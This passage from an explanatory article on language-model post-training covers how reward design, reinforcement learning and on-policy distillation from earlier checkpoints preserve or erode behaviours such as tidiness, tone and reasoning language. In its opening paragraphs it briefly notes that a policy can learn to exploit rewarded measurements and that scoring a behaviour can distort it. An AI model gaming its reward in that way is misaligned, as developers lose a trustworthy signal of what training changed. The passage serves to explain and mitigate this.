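The weakness of this approach is that somebody has to think of each behaviour before the reward can protect it. Adding tidiness and language to the reward doesn't protect the stopping point or the tone. As in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, it may even put more pressure on them if they compete with the rewarded behaviours for the same tokens.

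Scoring a behaviour can also distort it. *GLM-5* reports that training purely on model-generated text tends to produce a recognisable machine style, often verbose and formulaic. Z.ai therefore added responses by human experts as examples of good style. A style checklist would probably have missed the machine style, since a verbose, formulaic answer can satisfy every item.

Developers can reduce both problems by measuring more behaviours than they reward. The policy can't learn to exploit a measurement that isn't used in training, so that measurement remains a fairer indication of what has changed. If it reveals a new fault, developers can add a reward for correcting it in the next run. This is slower than using a KL penalty from the start, which covers behaviours nobody has listed, but it doesn't hold back the improvements.

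### Repairing the model afterwards

Developers can also let the model change freely during the reasoning stage and restore any lost behaviour later. DeepSeek did this for R1, and *GLM-5* describes the same general order, with reasoning first, then tool use, then the general stage.

Reinforcement learning can repair a behaviour only if the model still produces it often enough to be rewarded. Suppose tidy answers have fallen to one in 10,000. In a group of 32 responses, the size *GLM-5* uses for reasoning, the chance of even one tidy answer is about 0.3%. Supervised examples avoid this problem because they show the model tidy answers whether or not it would have written them.

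Consider a model in which a single parameter sets the log-odds of tidy output. If the model is tidy 0.01% of the time and the training examples are tidy 90% of the time, supervised training pushes that parameter up with a strength of 0.9 − 0.0001, or about 0.9. However, the earlier comparisons showed that supervised training on another model's text can cause more forgetting elsewhere, so it is better for a developer to notice the loss of tidiness before it is nearly complete.

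Later stages can also damage what earlier ones achieved. *GLM-5* warns that training for one objective after another may gradually erode previously learned abilities, and it adds a final stage to recover them. This stage is on-policy distillation, in which the model writes responses and learns from the probabilities that a teacher model gives to its tokens. The teachers are the versions saved at the end of earlier stages, and the questions come from the data on which each teacher trained. Every token receives the advantage

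A = ln [π_teacher(token | earlier text) / π(token | earlier text)].

The advantage is positive when the teacher assigns a token a higher probability than the current model does, and negative when it assigns a lower one. If the teacher is treated as the reference model, the advantage equals −ln ρ, the quantity that a KL penalty applies to the same token. Z.ai removed the penalty to speed up the reasoning stage, but its final stage uses much the same calculation, with several reference models and no reward for correct answers.

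*Beyond the Last Loop* (2026) makes the connection exact by replacing the reference model with a teacher in the usual objective, expected reward minus β times the KL divergence. As β grows, the reward matters less, and in the limit the policy only imitates the teacher. If the teacher answers correctly 60% of the time, the best policy at a β of 0.25 would be about 99% accurate, whereas pure distillation would aim for 60%. Distillation is therefore better suited to recovering behaviour than to improving on it.

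Like the KL penalty, it has difficulty restoring habits that have almost disappeared. In the tidiness example, a teacher that is tidy 90% of the time would push the log-odds up with a strength of only about 0.001, roughly 800 times weaker than supervised examples, because the model so rarely writes a tidy answer to learn from.

Other developers combine separately trained models in similar ways. Lambert writes that MiMo-V2-Flash's developers trained specialists in different fields and then distilled them into one model, and that NVIDIA used on-policy distillation across several fields for Nemotron-Cascade 2. According to Interconnects, Lambert's newsletter, MAI-Thinking-1's developers instead used supervised training on text from their specialists, followed by a final round of reinforcement learning.

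What distillation protects depends on the prompts and the teachers. Prompts drawn from several training stages cover far more than a KL penalty computed only on mathematics, so a teacher from the general stage can help preserve how the model writes letters. But a teacher also passes on its faults. If the reasoning stage has switched the model's reasoning from Korean to English, a teacher saved at the end of that stage will reason in English, and distilling from it will preserve the switch. To restore reasoning in Korean, the developer needs a teacher from before the reasoning stage or a reward for using Korean.
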